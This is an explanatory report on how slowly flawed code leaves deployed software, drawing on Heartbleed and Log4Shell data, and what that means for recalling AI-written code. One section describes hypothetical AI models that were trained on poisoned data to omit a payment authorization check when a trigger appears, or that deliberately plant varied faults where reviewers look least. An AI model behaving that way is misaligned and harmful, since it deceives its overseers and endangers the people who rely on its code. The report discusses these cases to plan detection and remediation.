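# How slowly flawed code leaves software in use, and what that implies for recalling code written by an AI model

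## What does it take to remove flawed code from software in use?

Remediation means removing a flaw from software that people already use. It involves finding the affected copies, installing a corrected version and checking that the correction has taken effect. Writing the correction is often the quick part. For both Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java component that keeps logs, a fix existed within days of the public announcement, yet flawed copies stayed in use for years. How long such copies last matters more now that AI models write a large share of new software, because one of those models could turn out to have been producing faulty code all along.

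### How a program is put together

Developers of most programs write some of the code themselves and take the rest from packages, which are pieces of software that other people publish for general use. The packages a program uses are called its dependencies. A dependency is direct if the program's developers chose it, and transitive if it is included only because another package needs it.

Packages are stored in public registries, such as Maven Central for Java and npm for JavaScript. Each project has a list of the packages it depends on directly and which versions to use. A build tool reads the list, downloads those packages and all the packages they depend on, and assembles the finished program. Someone then deploys the program by copying it to a server or device and starting it. The running copy usually has no connection to the registry, so it keeps using the old version of a package after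 a better one is published.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read private data or take control of the machine. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists them with the software versions they affect. A patch is a changed version of the software that removes the flaw.

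Many programs share the same packages, so a flaw in one package can affect many projects. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 832 CVEs in 257 Java projects and counted 29,952 other projects that depended on the flawed code. A tenth of the CVEs accounted for 72.1% of the exposure.

### The chain of remediation

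Once a flaw in a package becomes known, the package's maintainers publish a patch. Each organisation that uses the package then has to find its affected copies, install and test the patch, redeploy the system and check the result. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes much the same sequence and adds continued monitoring at the end, because a repaired system can become vulnerable again.

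A hypothetical dental clinic takes bookings through a small program on one server. Patients upload a photo of their insurance card, and the program places it on a PDF form. The clinic's developer wrote the booking code and installed a package that makes PDFs. That package depends on an image reader, which the developer has never heard of. Version 2.3 of the image reader has a vulnerability that lets an attacker run commands on the clinic's server by uploading a specially crafted photo.

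Somebody first has to find the flaw and make it known. The image reader's maintainers may well fix it in a routine release without saying so, to avoid alerting attackers, and then the clinic's developer has no reason to install the release quickly. Such fixes are common; of the 832 fixes that Hasan and colleagues examined, 43% carried no public reference to a vulnerability.

The maintainers also have to publish the patched version, 2.4, and they usually do so before the vulnerability is public. Among the 593 CVEs for which Hasan and colleagues could recover every date, about 82% had a fixed release before they were entered in the National Vulnerability Database. In the other 106 cases, the vulnerability was public for between a few days and more than four months before users had a fixed release to install. The figures for JavaScript are similar. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that 83.4%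 of vulnerabilities had a fix before publication, 9.7% got one afterwards, and 6.9% still had none.

Version 2.4 is now in the registry, but the clinic's PDF package still requires exactly version 2.3. Either the package's maintainers must also publish a new release, or the clinic's developer must override the requirement. To override it, the developer must know that the project uses the image reader, but the project's own list includes only the PDF package. For this reason, Souppaya and Scarfone want organisations to keep software inventories that include individual packages and libraries. They concede that a complete inventory may be impossible because machines and software change too often, and that an inventory soon misleads its users unless it is constantly updated.

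Suppose the developer does find the image reader and installs 2.4. The new version rejects a photo format that half the patients' phones produce, the tests fail, and the developer goes back to 2.3 until there is time to investigate. Souppaya and Scarfone describe this trade-off, which organisations have argued over for decades. Installing a patch quickly shortens the period in which attackers can strike, but skipping tests raises the chance that the patch itself stops the business. Some organisations cannot patch at once because they may have to wait for a scheduled outage, or for the manufacturer of a regulated machine to certify the change. In the meantime they can switch off the vulnerable feature or put a firewall in front of it, but only a patch, update or upgrade removes the vulnerability and keeps all the functions.

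The last steps look trivial and are easy to miss. The developer corrects the project's files, but the server keeps running the copy it loaded in March until somebody rebuilds the program and restarts it. Or the fix takes effect but nobody records the change, and six weeks later a disk fails and the clinic restores the whole server from an old backup that includes image reader 2.3. In each of these cases the flawed code is running, and in most of them somebody at the clinic has good reason to believe it isn't.

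Many copies can stay flawed even when every step in such a chain usually succeeds. If each of six steps succeeds for 95% of copies, and the failures are independent, then 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the copies are repaired and roughly a quarter stay flawed. Real failures are not independent, because they tend to cluster in the same neglected systems, and many only delay the repair.

The Java data also mostly show delay. Hasan and colleagues traced 1,677 cases in which a dependent project adopted a fixed release, and 85.3% of these came after the vulnerability was public. Most came through routine updates. Only 7.0% of the update discussions the researchers sampled mentioned the vulnerability, so the projects were largely fixing it by accident. Projects that had set up Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes dependency updates, to make regular version updates adopted fixes much faster. Their median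 time from release to adoption was 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects without the tool. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the tool, since teams that turn it on may be more careful anyway. The medians also cover only the updates that the researchers could trace, out of 44,450 pairings of a CVE with a dependent project.

Some delays are deliberate, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new release of a popular package, and the projects that update fastest receive it first. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes how Dependabot and several package managers added "cooldown" settings in 2025 and 2026, which hold back a new version for a set period after its release. A cooldown protects against bad updates but also delays good ones, including security fixes unless the developer exempts them.

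### Recalling code that a model wrote

All of this concerns flaws in packages, which are in some ways easier to remove than other flaws. A CVE announcement names the package, the affected versions and usually the version that fixes the flaw. Every copy of image reader 2.3 is identical, so one patch works for all of them.

An AI model can also be flawed, meaning that people find it produces faulty or harmful code after its code is already in use. A code recall would be an organised effort to find, check and, where necessary, replace the code that the model wrote. That code has no package name or version number, differs from one program to the next, and sits among lines that people or other models wrote, so no maintainer can publish a single patch for it. The clinic's developer could look up an image reader in an inventory, but may have kept no record of which functions a model drafted.

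AI models already write a large amount of code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 ahead of its stock-market listing. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing attributes more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September to Claude, and puts the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The filing does not define a contribution or specify how much of the generated code goes into service without human changes. Claude's share has grown very quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts it in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, and at more than 80% of the code entering production by the second quarter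 of 2026.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change code with little supervision, are also widely used outside AI companies. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites estimates that in early 2026 close to 30% of all projects on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, had adopted them, as had 76% of new projects. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million public repositories, which store projects' code and its history. In data running to April 2026, they found over 320,000 commits (recorded changes to a project) a month that were credited to an agent. The true number is higher, because several popular tools leave little or no mark in the history.

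### Three ways a model can be flawed

How hard a recall would be depends a good deal on what is wrong with the model. The mildest possibility, for which there is plenty of evidence, is that it repeats a careless mistake. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories and ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each change. They found 484,366 new issues. Nearly nine in ten were untidiness that makes code harder to maintain, but 28,931 could make a program fail and 22,687 were security issues, which included risky habits as well as holes that an attacker could use immediately. In one Microsoft project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that pasted a user-supplied table name into a database query, so an attacker who controlled that name could add their own commands. The code stayed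 in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

A mistake of this sort is much like an ordinary vulnerability. It has a recognisable form, so somebody can write a rule that describes it and run the rule over any code, without knowing who or what wrote it. The fix is familiar too, though a programmer has to adapt it to each place separately. The checkers raise some false alarms, but at a tolerable rate. When Liu and colleagues inspected a sample of reported issues by hand, about 14% proved to be false.

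Somebody can also poison a model's training data by planting examples that teach the model to misbehave only in response to a cue. Such a model might write sound code except when a request mentions a particular bank's payment system, and then leave out a check on who is asking for the money. Testers who do not know the cue will see nothing wrong. Even after they learn it, they need to know which code the model wrote in response to it, and the finished code does not contain the request. Old conversations with the model might contain it, if anyone kept them. There may also be a second cue that nobody has found. As with an ordinary vulnerability, there is a definite fault and cause, but the affected copies may share no visible feature that a search could use.

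The remaining possibility is that a model places faults deliberately, to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. It could put them where reviewers look least and vary their form, without relying on a fixed cue or a repeated mistake, so finding ten faults might give little help in finding the eleventh. An ordinary vulnerability does not adapt to the people searching for it. It would also be unwise to search with the same model, even though models are otherwise the obvious way to read so much code.

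A single fault rarely shows whether it came from carelessness or sabotage. The unchecked table name in the Microsoft project looks careless, but a saboteur could have written the same line to leave a way in. The cause nevertheless largely determines how much work is needed. Of the 302,579 commits in Liu and colleagues' collection, 5,142 introduced at least one detected security issue. If the cause is a careless habit that the checkers recognise, those are the commits to repair. If a single model had written all the commits and deliberately placed faults in them, every one would need examination, nearly sixty times as many, and a clean result from the checkers would be weak evidence that a commit was safe.

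## How quickly was Heartbleed removed, and what remained?

Heartbleed was a careless mistake in one widely used package. It got worldwide publicity, and a short patch was available on the day of the announcement, so conditions for a quick repair were close to ideal. Its removal was also unusually well measured, because anyone could test over the internet whether a server still had the flaw.

### How the flaw worked

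The package was OpenSSL, a free library that web servers, mail servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a feature called Heartbeat, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back.

OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single letter and state that it was 65,535 bytes long, the largest number that fits in the two-byte length field. The server stored the letter in its memory, copied 65,535 bytes starting from that letter, and sent them back. The bytes after the letter were whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include another user's password or the server's secret encryption key. The attacker could not choose which part of memory came back,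 but could repeat the request as often as they liked. OpenSSL kept no log of Heartbeat messages, so operators could not check afterwards whether anyone had attacked them this way.

The patch discards any message whose stated length exceeds its real length. Turning Heartbeat off would also have worked, and ordinary websites had little use for it, but OpenSSL had no setting to disable it, so operators had to rebuild the library from its source code to do so.

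Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently on 2 April, and the OpenSSL project published the patch and a warning on 7 April. By then CloudFlare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many large sites, had received private warnings. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues report in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that several Linux distributions had less than a day's notice, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw along with the public. They think this hasty disclosure delayed some of the patching.

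### What a full repair required

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to that site. The site keeps the matching private key secret, because anyone else who obtains it can pose as the site.

Suppose the dental clinic's server ran the flawed OpenSSL and an attacker extracted its private key on 8 April. The developer installs the patch on 9 April, which stops anyone from reading the server's memory through the flaw. But the attacker still has the key and can put up a copy of the booking page. If they can steer patients to it, perhaps through a café's Wi-Fi, the patients' browsers will show the usual padlock.

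The operator therefore has to generate a new key and have the authority issue a new certificate for it. The old certificate stays valid until it expires, and the attacker can keep using it, so the operator also has to ask the authority to revoke it, which adds it to a public list of certificates that browsers should reject. A full repair required patching, reissuing and revoking. A server that was only patched would pass any test for Heartbleed, even if an attacker still had its key.

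### The first two months

Durumeric and colleagues adapted ZMap, a tool for scanning the whole internet, to send a Heartbeat message with no content and a stated length of zero. Patched servers ignored the message, while vulnerable ones replied with a few bytes of random padding, which identified them without exposing anything private. The scans began two days after the announcement and were repeated on the million most popular websites and on random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses. A bug in the scanner recorded servers as safe if the test timed out. The researchers estimated that this missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, so their figures are slightly too low.

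Many operators had already patched by the time of the first scan, so the researchers estimated how many sites had been vulnerable at the start. About 60% of the popular sites that offered encrypted connections supported Heartbeat, and 91% of those ran on server software known to use OpenSSL. That gives an upper limit of 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55%. The lower limit came from an older survey, in which 32.6% of sites supported two newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had added in the same release as Heartbeat. Of those sites, 72.7% ran on affected server software, which gives 0.326 × 0.727, or about 24%.

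Twenty-two hours after the announcement, only five of the hundred most popular sites were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none were. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable at the first scan, down from between 24% and 55% at the start. Operators had therefore fixed between about half and four fifths of the affected sites in two days.

Many more sites patched during the first two weeks, but the vulnerable share fell very little from 26 April onwards. On 4 June, 3.1% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable, or between 6% and 13% of those that had been vulnerable at the start. Among all encrypted web servers on the internet, popular or not, the vulnerable share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the eight weeks to 4 June.

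A few companies had a large effect on these totals. On 9 April, ten networks, most of them run by hosting companies, held 57% of the vulnerable servers but only 8.6% of all encrypted web servers. When several of these networks patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of the whole internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day. A smooth average would hide how much of that fall came from a few decisions rather than from gradual patching by thousands of administrators.

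In a full scan on 24 April, Durumeric and colleagues found 588,686 machines still vulnerable, 56% of which were embedded devices, meaning computers built into other products. They identified 74 kinds of affected device and software package, including office printers, network drives, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza restaurants. The owner of a printer usually cannot install a new version of OpenSSL on it. They have to wait for the manufacturer to release an update, and then find out that their printer needs it.

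In some cases, the number of vulnerable devices grew. Robert Graham, a researcher at the security firm Errata Security, found about 6,000 vulnerable Hikvision security cameras in June 2014. Vice reported that he found more when he scanned again six months after the announcement. The reason was not clear, but people may still have been installing cameras with the old software.

### Telling the operators

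Three weeks after the announcement, many ordinary servers were still unpatched, although their operators could have patched them. Durumeric and colleagues used these servers in an experiment. They looked up each vulnerable IP address in a public register and took the email address listed there for reporting abuse. They left out embedded devices, as well as IP addresses registered to Amazon and to RIPE, the European address registry, because neither organisation directly manages the machines. That left about 4,600 contacts.

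The researchers randomly split the contacts into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April that explained the flaw, listed the contact's vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide. Group B served as the comparison until it received the same email on 7 May. The researchers rescanned the machines every eight hours and counted a contact as having begun to patch once at least one of its listed machines was safe.

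After a day, 20.6% of Group A had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of Group B. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, making Group A's rate 47% higher. More than 77% of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those had begun to patch within three weeks. Of the 59 replies clearly written by a person, 54 were friendly and two questioned whether the scan was legal.

Because contacts were assigned to the groups at random, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. The effect was narrower than the 47% suggests, though, because a hosting company with 500 vulnerable servers counted as having begun patching once it had fixed one. Group B caught up after its own email, and both groups levelled off at about 57%. The other 43% or so had not repaired a single listed machine a couple of weeks after their warning. Since both groups were eventually warned, the experiment shows that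 a direct warning speeds up patching, but not how many operators would have patched eventually without one.

The researchers also sent a short survey to the operators who had replied positively, and 17 answered. All 17 had known about Heartbleed and had already done something about it. Most said machines were still vulnerable because they did not control those servers directly or because their own scans had missed them. The sample is small and favorably disposed, but the answers suggest that the useful part of the email was the list of addresses. These operators already knew Heartbleed was dangerous but needed to know which machines they had missed, the same problem the clinic's developer had with the image reader.

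### Counts after 2014

Later counts are rougher, and even in the first month two methods gave very different results. eWeek reported that Graham scanned the internet on 8 May 2014 and found 318,239 vulnerable systems. That was about half of his count a month earlier, but also only slightly more than half of the 588,686 that Durumeric and colleagues had found on 24 April. Patching is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because Durumeric and colleagues saw almost none in the week after 24 April. TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers* lists reasons why Graham's figure may be too low: some servers were behind firewalls, he tested only the standard port for encrypted web pages, and his internet provider's network was congested.

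*Heartbleed in Österreich* (2014), by Austria's computer emergency team CERT.at, reports that the number of vulnerable web servers under the country's .at domain fell from 1,850 on 19 April to 740 at the end of July, and the number of vulnerable mail servers from 1,000 to 520. The decline was slower for mail servers, perhaps because most of the publicity concerned websites.

Most later figures come from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (Paganini, 2017) reports that Shodan listed 238,000 vulnerable systems in November 2015 and 237,539 in March 2016. By 22 January 2017 the total was just under 200,000, including 42,032 in the United States. Eight days later it was about 180,000, according to *180,000 servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed* (Bushell-Embling, 2017). This drop of a tenth, nearly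 three years after the patch, could equally reflect a burst of repairs after the press coverage or the way Shodan collects and refreshes its data.

The latest exact count with a date is 204,878 vulnerable systems, obtained from Shodan on 16 November 2020 and reported in *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (Kopriva, 2020). At face value, this total is only 14% lower than five years earlier, and higher than in 2017. The counts vary too much to establish that the number rose, but they make it likely that many systems were still vulnerable more than six years after the patch was released.

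Kopriva checked a small subset of Shodan's results by hand, across several vulnerabilities, and found that most were correct. But he cautions in *Passive detection of internet-connected systems affected by vulnerabilities* (2023) that most of Shodan's vulnerability checks are not fully accurate, because they rely on version numbers and other indirect signs. Some of the systems may also be honeypots, machines that researchers deliberately leave looking vulnerable to attract attackers. Kopriva said of a different flaw that he was sure some of the listed systems were honeypots, but that he could not tell how many from Shodan's data.

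Even an accurate count would not show how much harm the remaining systems could do. When CERT.at (2017) looked into the domains still vulnerable in Austria, it found that one web server hosted 809 of them, about half the total, and another hosted 480. The domains on the first server were unused, and those on the second only displayed notices that they were for sale, so nobody would be sending passwords to them. A forgotten firewall at a hospital would count the same as one of these domains, although leaving it vulnerable could do much more harm.

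No later source gives an exact total. Dark Reading's *15M+ Services & Apps Remain Sitting Ducks for Known Exploits* describes a Shodan search by the security firm Rezilion for flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Heartbleed ranked fifth, and the ninth-ranked flaw had almost 52,000 instances, so Heartbleed had at least that many. The catalogue dates from 2021, so the search is more recent than Kopriva's count. The total has probably fallen since, because old servers are going out of service. Kopriva (2025), in *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025*, found that the number of web servers supporting SSLv3, an obsolete encryption standard, fell from almost 2 million to just over 1 million during that year. This is indirect evidence at best, because a server can support SSLv3 without having Heartbleed.

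### What the patch could not repair

All of these counts cover only unpatched systems. They leave out patched systems that kept a key an attacker might already have copied, and there were far more of those in April 2014.

In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to April 2014 to identify 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains. They inferred which servers had been vulnerable before they were patched from the combination of features each server offered. This was possible because very few common encryption libraries had ever supported Heartbeat, and a second optional feature distinguished OpenSSL from its nearest alternative. The method correctly identified 98.1% of 8,651 servers that an earlier scan had found vulnerable.

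Three weeks after the announcement, only about 10% of the affected sites were still running the flawed code. Zhang and colleagues counted 107,712 certificates whose keys could have leaked, but the owners had reissued only 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. Of the certificates reissued in response to Heartbleed, 4.1% used the same key as before, so they gave no protection if that key had leaked.

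Durumeric and colleagues found even lower numbers among popular sites that were still vulnerable on 9 April. Of these, 73% patched within the month after the announcement but only 10.1% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those that did kept the old key. The two studies are compatible because this sample left out the most diligent operators, who had patched and replaced their certificates before 9 April.

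Revocation also showed little sign of catching up. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that owners had not yet revoked *t* days after the announcement:

share not revoked = 0.830 + 0.179 × e^(−0.073*t*)

The first term stays constant, while the second shrinks to about a fifth of its initial size in three weeks. If the trend had continued, 83% of the certificates would have expired without being revoked. Three weeks is little data for such a forecast, but revocation clearly slowed during that time.

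Some of the reluctance to replace certificates was reasonable. Heartbleed left no log, so operators could not tell whether their keys had been stolen, and replacing a certificate takes time and sometimes costs money. Durumeric and colleagues compared the response with that to a 2008 flaw in Debian, a version of Linux. That flaw had produced keys so predictable that attackers could list them all, and everyone knew the old keys were worthless. Operators patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian flaw but replaced their certificates more slowly, and the researchers suspect that uncertainty about theft was the reason.

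Patching was also much easier than revoking certificates. Ubuntu and other systems could install the fix automatically, whereas a person had to apply to the authority to revoke a certificate, and revocations fell every weekend. Ninety-five percent of the authorities had updated their revocation lists within the previous day, so the lists were not causing the delay. Cost was a problem for some. StartCom, which issued certificates for free, charged for revoking them, and CloudFlare estimated that distributing the list of its revoked certificates would cost about $400,000 a month in bandwidth.

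The benefit of this effort was also doubtful. In *Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Dumitraș, one of Zhang's co-authors, points out that many browsers accept a certificate if they cannot reach the list of revoked certificates, and that an attacker may be able to block access to it. He also thinks many administrators did not understand why a new certificate was not enough. Sites belonging to Yahoo, Credit Suisse and the US Senate were among those that reissued certificates without revoking the old ones.

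A year after Heartbleed was announced, the certificate company Venafi claimed that three quarters of the world's 2,000 largest companies were still vulnerable. ITPro's *Have we done enough to battle Heartbleed flaw?* reports that other experts doubted this. Venafi counted companies that had not finished every step of the repair, but a company that has patched and kept its old certificate is at risk only if somebody took its private key while the server was vulnerable.

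Patching did not help anyone whose key or password had already been stolen, though. Of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked, a fifth were valid for at least another two years, and some until 2020, so an attacker with the old key could still impersonate the site. An attacker who had recorded a site's encrypted traffic could also use a stolen key to read it, unless the site used forward secrecy, which protects old sessions even if the key leaks later. In May 2014 only 44% of the connections that Durumeric and colleagues observed used it. Attackers also stole login details and used them to take 28 bitcoins, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam.

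Nobody knows how much other data leaked. The first attack Durumeric and colleagues detected came 21.5 hours after the announcement. They found no earlier attempts in stored traffic from four networks, but those records covered only parts of the two years the flaw had existed.

Removing flawed code stops it from exposing more data but doesn't protect the data it has already exposed. The same would be true of code written by an AI model. If a model had built login pages that saved customers' passwords to a publicly readable file, the customers would still have to change their passwords after developers replaced every page. Someone would first have to work out which customers to tell, which the replacement code would not show.

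## Why is the vulnerable Log4j still being downloaded?

Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Java logging package Log4j, made headlines around the world, as Heartbleed had, and the first fix came out a day after the flaw became public. Five years later, one in ten downloads of the affected component is still a vulnerable version (Woollacott, 2026, *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*). Few developers choose such a version deliberately. Their build tools download it because the project's files, or those of a package it depends on indirectly, have listed that version for years and nobody has changed them.

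### How logged text could run code

Programs keep logs so that their operators can see what happened, and many Java programs use Log4j to write them. If a patient mistypes a password on a dental clinic's booking page, the program might log the time and the username the patient entered.

Log4j version 2 could also automatically replace specially marked expressions in a line with values it looked up. One kind of lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which can fetch objects from other computers. A member of the public contributed this feature in July 2013, and Log4j's volunteer developers accepted it.

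Log4j processed these expressions wherever they appeared in a message, including in text from users. An attacker could therefore use the clinic's username box to enter an expression that pointed to a server they controlled. Log4j would contact that server, and the clinic's program would load and run the code the server sent back. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the clinic had to click on anything.

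The flaw was hard to spot because the lookup was working as designed. Log4j's developers told the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major security incidents, that automated security tests would not have caught it. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concludes that an expert in JNDI's risks could have found it in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) notes that people had warned about those risks several times and that JNDI had contributed to at least one earlier vulnerability.

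### Four releases in eighteen days

On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j. The developers prepared a fix in their public code repository, as open-source projects usually do, and marked a version as a trial release on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security firm posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack. The Review Board thought the firm might have worked out the flaw from the trial release, but could not confirm it. Apache then released the fix earlier than planned, as version 2.15.0, on 10 December.

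Three more releases followed by the end of the month:

| Version | December 2021 | What it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 | Log4Shell in Log4j's default configuration |
| 2.16.0 | 13 | A similar attack through stored values, such as login names |
| 2.17.0 | 18 | Expressions that referred to themselves and could crash the program |
| 2.17.1 | 28 | A way to run code for someone who could already edit Log4j's settings |

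Version 2.15.0 did not fully protect operators who had changed the default configuration so that Log4j added a stored value, such as the user's login name, to every line it wrote. Log4j still processed any expression in that value. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* (2021) describes the remaining danger as a denial-of-service attack, which could stop the program from working. This description understated the danger. The project's current security page, Apache Logging Services' *Security*, rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and explains that attackers could run code remotely in some environments. An operator who had read only the first description could reasonably have decided to delay the second update.

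The temporary advice changed too. Sonatype's *Log4Shell Help for Central Publishers* (2021), a notice from the company that runs Maven Central, first told people who could not update to switch off lookups through a setting. Three days later it added that Apache no longer considered this adequate. Users of older Java versions needed separate releases of Log4j, some of which came out a few days after the main ones.

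Even the version that fixed the last flaw in the table is slightly unclear. The Review Board and Sonatype's notice give 2.17.1, whereas Apache's security page now gives 2.17.0. The Board found that the run of new flaws had caused confusion and "patching fatigue" among the people applying the patches. On 17 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j, and Apache released two more versions before that deadline.

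### Fixes that wait for other fixes

Unlike Heartbleed's patch, which had to reach server operators, Log4j's often had to pass through the maintainers of several other packages first. Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central a week after the disclosure and found that 35,863 packages, more than 8% of the registry, had at least one version that depended on the affected code. The average vulnerability affects 2%. About 7,000 of the packages depended on Log4j directly. The other 80% depended on it through other packages, in most cases five levels down and in some as many as nine.

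Google later corrected the total. Log4j's two main packages are log4j-api, which contains the commands that programs call, and log4j-core, which does the logging. The original CVE entry named both, but only log4j-core had the flaw. Counting log4j-core alone reduced the total to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of the registry. The 80% figure and the figures for depth come from the larger group.

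Suppose the clinic's booking program is written in Java and sends appointment reminders using a package called Reminder. Reminder uses Mailer to send email, Mailer uses Template to fill in the patient's name, and Template uses log4j-core to record errors. When log4j-core 2.15.0 comes out, Template's maintainer has to change the version Template requires, test it and publish a new release. Until then, Mailer's maintainer has no safe version of Template to move to. Reminder's maintainer has to wait for Mailer, and the clinic's developer has to wait for Reminder.

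That makes four updates in a row. They would take about six weeks at the median pace Hasan and colleagues found for Java projects with Dependabot, and more than 14 months at the median pace for projects without it. Delays would vary by package, but one slow maintainer can hold up every update that follows. If Template's maintainer responded to 2.15.0 immediately, the whole sequence had to start again three days later for 2.16.0.

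The clinic's developer can replace the old Log4j without waiting for Template to update. By convention, Java packages specify one exact version of each dependency, but the build tool overrides that version if it finds another nearer the top of the dependency tree. If the developer adds log4j-core 2.17.1 to the clinic's own list, the tool will use it instead of the older version Template specifies, which works as long as Template is compatible with the new one. The developer could find the old Log4j with a single command that prints the tree, but would need a reason to run it.

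JavaScript developers, by contrast, often accept a range of versions, so the next build picks up a patched package without any action by the maintainers of intermediate packages. This also delivers broken or malicious releases quickly, so some projects now use cooldowns, which delay the adoption of new releases.

Maintainers moved fast at first, publishing safe releases for 4,620 of the packages in Google's original count, or 13%, in less than a week. Google still expected the work to take years, because maintainers had fixed only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical vulnerabilities on Maven Central. In these figures, a package counts as fixed once its maintainer has published a safe release, even if nobody has installed it.

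### What people download

Sonatype can see which versions of Log4j people download from Maven Central. It also sells tools that block vulnerable packages, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

In the first month after the disclosure, people downloaded Log4j more than 10 million times, and 43% of those downloads were vulnerable to Log4Shell, according to IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* (2022). By 2025 the share had fallen to 13%. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) puts total downloads at 299,643,258 in data to November, so about 39 million were vulnerable. Sonatype's annual report, *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), puts the number of vulnerable downloads at more than 42 million. The one-in-ten figure that Woollacott reports for 2026 also comes from Sonatype but refers specifically to log4j-core, so some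 of the apparent improvement since 2025 could reflect a difference in what Sonatype counted.

The number of vulnerable downloads has fallen much less than their share of all downloads. There were at least 4.3 million in the first month and an average of about 3.5 million a month in 2025. Total downloads nearly tripled over the same period, so most of the fall in the share came from growth in safe downloads. The comparison is rough, because the first month included the Christmas holidays and many people were rebuilding their software in an emergency.

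The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads varies widely by country. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) compares the ten countries with the most developers. The share was 29% in India, 28% in China, 22% in Japan, 9% in the United States, and 8% in both Brazil and France. The other four were between 10% and 14%. Sonatype assigned each download to a country by its IP address, so a team in Bangalore that builds its software on a rented server in Virginia would count as American. The figures therefore show where software is built and are only a rough guide to where its developers are.

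For a Java package, 13% is low. The XML package jdom2 also received a security fix in December 2021. Moving from the flawed version, 2.0.6, to the patched one, 2.0.6.1, is about as small as an upgrade can be. Yet more than 371 million jdom2 downloads in 2025, or 58%, were still of the flawed version. Its flaw only lets an attacker crash a program, and it never made the news. The two packages have different users, but the contrast suggests that the alarm over Log4Shell prompted many people to upgrade, and that users respond much more slowly to flaws that cause less alarm.

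### Downloads, applications and servers

Sonatype's figures seem to conflict with those of Veracode, a company that checks its customers' software for flaws. Veracode's *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2023) covers scans of 38,278 applications that used Log4j, from 3,866 organisations, between August and November 2023. Only 2.8% of the applications had a version vulnerable to Log4Shell. Two years later, Sonatype found that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

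Each download is one request for a file, and a single application can make any number of them. Many companies build their software automatically after every change, on a temporary machine that starts out empty and has to fetch every package again. A machine that keeps a cache of the files it has fetched may need to download each version only once. Of two popular Java build tools, Gradle repeats downloads about four times as often as Maven, because people commonly run it on temporary machines. Three cloud providers account for 86% of all Maven Central downloads. Some of the organisations with the most repeat downloads make more than 5,000 of them a week.

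Differences like these could easily explain the gap between 2.8% and 13%. Suppose four of 100 applications that use Log4j 2 have a vulnerable version. If each of the 96 safe applications downloads Log4j once a month and each of the four vulnerable ones does so four times, the vulnerable ones make 16 of the 112 downloads, or 14%. Nobody has shown that vulnerable applications download Log4j more often, but the example shows that the download share is a poor guide to how many applications are vulnerable.

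Download counts can also understate how much vulnerable code is in use. A large company may download log4j-core 2.14 once, keep it in an internal repository and supply it to hundreds of its own projects. A program that nobody has rebuilt since 2020 generates no new downloads, even if attackers can reach it. Downloads mostly measure what people are building now, so they miss the kind of old, forgotten systems that made up much of what remained vulnerable to Heartbleed.

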